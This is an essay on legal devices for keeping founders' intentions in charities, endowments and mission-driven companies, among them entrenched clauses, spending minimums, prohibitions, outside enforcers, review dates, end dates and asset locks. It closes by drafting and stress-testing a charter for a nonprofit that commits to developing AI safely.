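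In his 1869 essay "Endowments" (*The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume V*), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that the law should protect a founder's terms for about fifty to a hundred years, except where they clearly harmed the public. He saw each endowment as an experiment that needs enough time to succeed or fail. After that, he would let the state change the purpose entirely, but only to another permanent one, so that ministers short of money could not spend the fund on current expenses.

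Mill worried mainly that a majority that controlled every gift would never fund unpopular ideas. He had some reason to worry, since Massachusetts's highest court ruled in 1865 that a bequest to win women the vote was not charitable, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Immortality for Foundations Can Pose Big Challenges in Shifting Times*.

Sir Arthur Hobhouse, a reforming English lawyer, wanted to abolish perpetual charitable trusts. The Spectator reviewed his book *The dead hand* in March 1880 and thought he might have overstated his case. But it accepted his answer to the usual objection that people would give less if the state could alter their gifts. He pointed out that the Reformation began with attacks on endowments and ended with many new ones.

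Julius Rosenwald, who made his fortune at the retailer Sears, Roebuck, thought trustees were a bigger danger than founders. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Julius Rosenwald's Crusade*, an extract from a biography by his grandson Peter Ascoli, quotes his complaint that trustees of large funds like to conserve the principal and even add to it. The study of university endowments that found leaders hoarding money after market losses supports his complaint. He also collected examples of obsolete charities, including one in St. Louis that helped travelers heading west by covered wagon and whose money sat unused after the railroad came. A. Lawrence Lowell, the president of Harvard, replied that future generations might be less generous than Rosenwald assumed.

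Modern arguments for following founders' wishes rest partly on fairness to people who gave on stated terms. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Protecting Your Legacy* (2022) treats following a donor's wishes as an ethical obligation, though without "slavish adherence to minute details". Andrew Serazin, writing in Stanford Social Innovation Review as president of the Templeton World Charity Foundation, makes a more practical argument. The investor Sir John Templeton left about 1,000 pages of guidance, which Serazin says keeps the foundation from chasing fashionable causes. For example, the foundation pays for research on forgiveness, which few others fund.

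Serazin advises founders to write down values and principles instead of specific instructions, which is sensible if they trust their successors. But one of his own trustees calls Templeton's intent "an elastic fabric", and an outsider would find it very hard to prove that anyone had interpreted it too loosely. Founders who worry that money or ambition will sway later boards need firmer terms.

### What happened where organizations tried each device

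| Device | Organization | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Entrenched purpose clause | Wellcome Trust | The objects have stayed the same since 2001 while strategy has changed |
| Minimum spending figure | Howard Hughes Medical Institute | Spending more than tripled between 1983 and 1986 |
| Named prohibition | Google | Management deleted it |
| Named prohibition | Mozilla | Mozilla withdrew its promise never to sell data |
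| Named prohibition | Anthropic | The company kept its two limits and lost defense work |
| Outside enforcer | OpenAI | The nonprofit kept control of the company |
| Outside enforcer | Princeton | The parties settled before a court decided what the gift meant |
| Independent appointment of directors | Anthropic | One of the trust's four seats stood empty for months |
| Public reason for each change | Anthropic | Outsiders could follow the changes but not stop them |
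| Scheduled review of the purpose | None | Anthropic has revised its policy on dates it chose |
| Fixed end date | None | The Hughes institute plans to fund its programs in perpetuity |
| Lock on assets | Howard Hughes Medical Institute | The aircraft company stayed with the charity when Hughes died |

### Fixed wording, spending figures and prohibitions

An entrenched clause is one that the board cannot change alone, or cannot change at all. It matters only when somebody tries to amend it. Local Trust's *Information on asset locks* (2021) notes that voluntary versions have a basic weakness because members who can make the rules can also amend them, unless the rules require a large majority. Wellcome's clause 17 avoids this weakness by entrenching the amendment rule as well.

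Entrenchment cannot stop a board from reinterpreting the clause, and it can make outdated terms hard to change. Cecil Rhodes's scholarships excluded women until 1977, and Serazin notes that changing the trust took an act of Parliament. Founders can therefore entrench a broad purpose fairly safely, but entrenching a detailed one risks locking in restrictions that later need to change.

A minimum spending figure applies every year without anyone having to accuse the board of wrongdoing. The 3.5% rule at Hughes's institute had the best record of any device in the table, but tax law and the IRS backed it. A founder who writes "at least 10% on safety" has no such backing, so the charter must define safety work and name somebody to check the accounts. A board may also treat the minimum as its target.

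A named prohibition becomes relevant when somebody proposes the forbidden act. It is easy to monitor because a single example proves a breach. Foley & Lardner's *The Coming Wave of Third-Party Enforcement Mechanisms to Protect Donor Intent* gives the hypothetical case of a homeless shelter whose donor forbids it to spend any of the gift on seeking government money.

Most of the failures in the table came from where the organization put the prohibition. Google and Mozilla put theirs in documents that managers could rewrite, which were easier to change than a charter. Wording can also defeat a prohibition. Under a "principal purpose" test like Google's, a company could defend a targeting system by calling it a surveillance tool.

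### Enforcers, appointed directors and public reasons

An outside enforcer needs a right to sue, information about what the board is doing, and enough staff to act on it. American attorneys general have the right to sue, but only thirteen states had a charities department in the attorney general's office, according to a 2005 count cited in Philanthropy Roundtable's *Protecting Donor Intent*. *Protecting Donor Intent* also quotes David Wilkinson, a former Utah attorney general, who thought administrators ignore donors because "they can't get caught".

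Donors might enforce the restrictions on their gifts. An October 2002 draft of the model endowment law that most states later adopted would have let them sue over restricted gifts, but the drafters dropped that section. The right would have covered gifts worth more than $500,000, or more than 5% of the charity's assets, and would have lapsed thirty years after the last donation.

Some states have since let donors enforce endowment agreements. Faegre Drinker's *Montana Allows Donor Standing for Endowment Violations* counts Montana, in April 2025, as the fifth to do so, and Philanthropy Roundtable also counts North Carolina. Under the Montana Legislature's *SB 134* (2025), a donor must give the charity 90 days' written notice and sue within three years of discovering the violation. Counting from discovery suits slow changes better than counting from the first step, though a judge must still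 decide when the donor knew enough for the three years to begin. Florida, Oklahoma and South Carolina considered similar bills in 2026, but none passed.

Specialist regulators have more information but also more cases. The Charity Commission's *Casework and registrations data* (2026) records 5,684 new cases of regulatory concern and 4,966 closures in the year to March 2026, so the backlog grew.

Under independent appointment, someone other than the sitting board chooses some of the directors. It takes effect when a seat falls vacant, so it can change a board's outlook without a lawsuit. Anthropic's trust is the leading example among AI developers. An appointer can still choose badly or leave a seat empty, and an appointed director may come to share the managers' views. A charter can name someone else to fill an empty seat after, say, 90 days, but the other problems are harder to fix. Rosenwald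 limited his fund's trustees, other than himself and the fund's president, to six consecutive years. Such a limit removes stubborn trustees along with complacent ones.

A charter can also require the board to publish a reason whenever it changes a governing text. A board can make a commercial decision sound principled, but an enforcer can later compare the reason it gave at the time with the minutes and the accounts. A dated notice also gives the time limit for a lawsuit a clear starting point, which Musk's case against OpenAI lacked. Under this requirement, xAI would have had to explain its change of status, which it did not announce. A board that changed its conduct but not its governing texts would not have to explain itself unless the charter also required regular reports on its work.

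### Review dates and end dates

When reviews are scheduled, the question of whether a board has drifted from its charter comes up at set times, so nobody has to accuse the board of drift to raise it. The British Broadcasting Corporation (BBC) has worked this way for a century. Its royal charter expires, usually after about ten years, and the government reviews it before granting another. The current charter runs from January 2017 to December 2027.

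Charter reviews have changed much about the BBC but not its central purpose. The 2007 charter created the BBC Trust to oversee the broadcaster. The 2017 charter abolished the Trust and made Ofcom, the communications regulator, responsible for regulating the BBC. The list of public purposes shrank from six to five, but the mission is still to "inform, educate and entertain".

A review can also go wrong, because an organization that needs the reviewer's approval to survive is in a poor position to bargain. In July 2015, seventeen months before its charter expired, the BBC agreed to take over the cost of free television licenses for people over 75, which the government had been paying. In return, the license fee would rise with inflation. Mill had warned against this use of public-interest money. The BBC later stopped giving free licenses to most of those households.

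A foundation with a fixed end date has no board after that date to reinterpret its purpose. In 1928 Rosenwald told the trustees of the Rosenwald Fund to spend all principal and interest within 25 years of his death. The fund had about $20 million and a broad purpose, which the Jewish Daily Bulletin reported as the "welfare of mankind".

The fund's assets were all in Sears stock, which fell from $190 a share in October 1929 to $10 in June 1932, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Rosenwald Fund a Precursor of the Gates Foundation*. The fund cut a few jobs, and Rosenwald at one point suggested merging it with two other foundations. He died in January 1932, which set the deadline at January 1957. The fund spent its last money in 1948, nine years early, having given away more than $70 million by the count in Wikipedia's *Rosenwald Fund*. Its fellowships supported W. E. B. Du Bois, Zora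 Neale Hurston and Ralph Ellison, who wrote *Invisible Man* on his.

The end date kept trustees from hoarding the money for long, as Rosenwald wanted. It did not specify what the money was for, so a careless board could still have wasted all of it before the deadline. Few donors have copied him. The John M. Olin and Aaron Diamond foundations closed as their founders wished, but Ascoli admits that Rosenwald's campaign had little lasting effect. In 1969 Representative Wright Patman and Senator Albert Gore Sr. proposed the same 25-year limit for all new foundations, but Congress did not adopt it. An end date also suits a fund better than an organization that makes something, because the organization's users would have to go elsewhere when it closed.

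### Locking the assets: community interest companies

Britain's community interest company (CIC) is a limited company built around a lock on its assets. It trades like any other company but must serve a community. Parliament created the form in 2004, and the first CICs registered in 2005. A company that benefits only one employer's staff, or has political motives, does not qualify, according to *Community interest companies*, a guide from the accountants' institute ICAEW.

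The CIC Regulator's *Asset locked body mystery revealed* (2019) lists the ways in which assets can leave the company:

- at full market value
- to a charity or other locked body that the company's articles name
- to another locked body, if the regulator consents
- for the benefit of the community

A CIC's dividends cannot exceed 35% of a year's distributable profits, and when it closes, its remaining assets go to another asset-locked body. The lock also survives some changes of legal form. Under the FCA's *RFCCBS 3.7 Conversion from a community interest company*, a CIC can become a community benefit society with a similar statutory lock. By contrast, members of an ordinary company could vote to remove a voluntary lock.

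Each community interest company files a public report every year on how its work benefited the community, whom it consulted, what it paid its directors and what assets it transferred. If something goes badly wrong, the regulator can order the company's property transferred to an official who holds it in trust.

The regulator has seldom used these powers, either because few cases called for them or because it did not look for cases. The CIC Regulator's *Annual Report 2024 to 2025* (2025) records 37,081 companies, 36 complaints, none of them about asset transfers, and no formal investigations. The office spent £380,212 that year, about £10 per company, and collected more than that in fees, so the companies paid for somewhat more supervision than they got.

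Zero complaints about transfers could mean that the asset lock works or, as Preston suggests in *We need pumped up CICs regulation, not a watered-down watchdog*, that the public has never heard of the regulator. The Fundraising Regulator received 73 complaints about CICs in the year to August 2025, twice as many as the CIC regulator. Those concerned fundraising, so they are not evidence of stolen assets, but they suggest that dissatisfied people take their complaints elsewhere.

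The asset lock has gaps even when somebody enforces it. A board can pay itself generously, within reason, and the exception for transfers "for the benefit of the community" is about as vague as a broad purpose clause. Companies can also use locked assets as collateral, according to the CIC Regulator's *Community interest companies information pack*, so a lender might end up with them. Investors have put pressure on the terms too, and the CIC Regulator's *Community Interest Companies*, a response to a consultation on the dividend and interest caps, records proposals to loosen both. The lock also doesn't require a company to do anything useful with the money it keeps.

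### Drafting "develop AI safely for the benefit of humanity"

Suppose some researchers found a nonprofit corporation and want its charter to commit it to "develop AI safely for the benefit of humanity". As it stands, the clause sets no level of safety and would cover almost any useful product. The founders could keep its breadth in the purpose and put the firm commitments underneath:

| Part | First draft |
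|---|---|
| Fixed purpose | The corporation exists to develop artificial intelligence that benefits the public, and to prevent its systems from causing serious harm. The board may not change this sentence without a court's approval. |
| Spending duty | Each year the corporation shall spend at least 10% of its total expenditure on research into preventing harm from AI. An outside auditor shall certify the figure. |
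| Testing duty | At least 30 days before releasing a system, the corporation shall publish an outside tester's report on its dangers. |
| Prohibition | The corporation shall not build or supply a system that attacks people unless a human being approves each attack. |
| Review | On January 1, 2030, and every three years after that, a panel chosen by the enforcers shall report on whether the duties and the prohibition still serve the purpose. The board may change them only in the six months after a report, with the enforcers' consent and a published reason. |
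| Enforcers | The attorney general and a named research institute may each inspect the corporation's records and sue to enforce these terms. The corporation shall pay the institute's reasonable costs, up to $1 million a year. |

The review does not change the purpose, and if the panel or the board does nothing, the old duties continue. The corporation therefore never has to negotiate for its existence as the BBC does. Fixed dates also stop a board from choosing a convenient moment to drop a promise.

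A court may not recognize the institute's right to sue if it appears only in the charter, so the founders could also put the same terms in their gift agreement and sign a contract with the institute. Philanthropy Roundtable notes that some state courts enforce gift agreements as contracts, and that some do so only if the agreement sends the money elsewhere when the charity breaks the terms. The agreement could name another charity to receive it.

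### Testing the draft

**A cash shortage.** The corporation spends $500 million a year, including $50 million on safety research. Then income collapses and it cuts total spending to $200 million. The required minimum falls to $20 million, so the duty doesn't bankrupt it. But the board could move $15 million of routine product testing into the safety budget:

$5 million of research + $15 million of product testing = $20 million, or 10%

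The auditor would certify the figure even though real safety research had fallen by 90%. The duty needs a definition of safety research that excludes any testing the corporation must do anyway to sell its products.

Next, an army offers $80 million for a drone system that picks its own targets. The draft forbids the sale, and the board cannot change that before the next review. Without the sale, the corporation may have to merge or close. The board could fairly object that a closed developer protects nobody and that the army will buy from someone less careful. Founders who agree should leave the prohibition out, because a prohibition that is lifted when money is short only blocks sales the corporation can afford to refuse.

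**A change in technology.** The testing duty begins with a "release", but a developer may do its most dangerous work with unreleased systems, as the Hugging Face attack showed. The duty should therefore apply before a system first gets access to outside networks, or before anyone beyond its developers and testers uses it. The definition of a system also matters, because if the corporation updates its models every week, a 30-day wait for each update would be unworkable and the board could reasonably object.

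AI can change a lot in three years, so the charter needs a way to fix such problems between reviews. Charity law may already provide one. The testing interval is an administrative term, so the board could ask a court for permission to deviate from it, and the enforcers could oppose the request.

Suppose most directors owe their seats to a large commercial partner. They cannot delete the duties, but they can hire a lenient tester. The enforcers should therefore have to approve the tester, much as Anthropic's trustees approve its outside reviewers. The directors can also spend the 10% on mediocre research, because a percentage requirement doesn't control quality.

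Their best move would be to sell the models to an ordinary company. Nothing in the first draft prevents this, and even a community interest company's asset lock allows a sale at full market value. Cash was a good substitute for Henry Wellcome's trustees' drug company shares because it paid for the same research, but it is a poor substitute for this corporation's models because its commitments concern how people use them, and the buyer would be free of those commitments. The charter should allow a sale only to a buyer who accepts the testing duty and the prohibition in a contract that the institute can enforce. The partner's directors will certainly point out that this will lower the price.

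### When the text ages or the enforcer does nothing

Specific terms go out of date. Dale (2017) gives the examples of Lenin, who might not want to finish a new dacha for the Czar, and a polio charity that was still improving breathing machines after the vaccine arrived. The harm depends on the kind of term. An obsolete prohibition usually does no harm, because nobody wants to do what it forbids. An obsolete duty wastes money every year, and an obsolete purpose can leave a whole fund idle, like the one for covered wagons. These differences are a reason to keep the purpose broad and review the duties often.

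A prohibition can also turn out to be wrong. If hostile armies deployed autonomous weapons widely, people who share the founders' purpose might see the ban as a mistake. The review allows a change, but only if the enforcers agree, and they may be slower than the board to see the need. Any commitment that a board cannot drop at will involves some delay.

The objection that enforcers lack expertise is weaker against this draft than against the original clause. A clerk can check compliance with the testing duty by comparing the date of a report with the date of a release. The named institute is better placed to judge harder questions, such as whether the safety research is any good.

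An enforcer's lack of will is harder to fix by drafting. An attorney general has elections to win and may prefer a case with identifiable victims. A second enforcer helps, because both would have to lose interest before the duties lapsed. The two should also have different interests. A government that buys AI for its own police or army may want the prohibition gone, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests how hard it might push. A research institute has no such motive, but a small one that receives $1 million a year from the corporation might hesitate to sue it. To reduce that risk, the founders could put ten years of the money into a separate account at the start.
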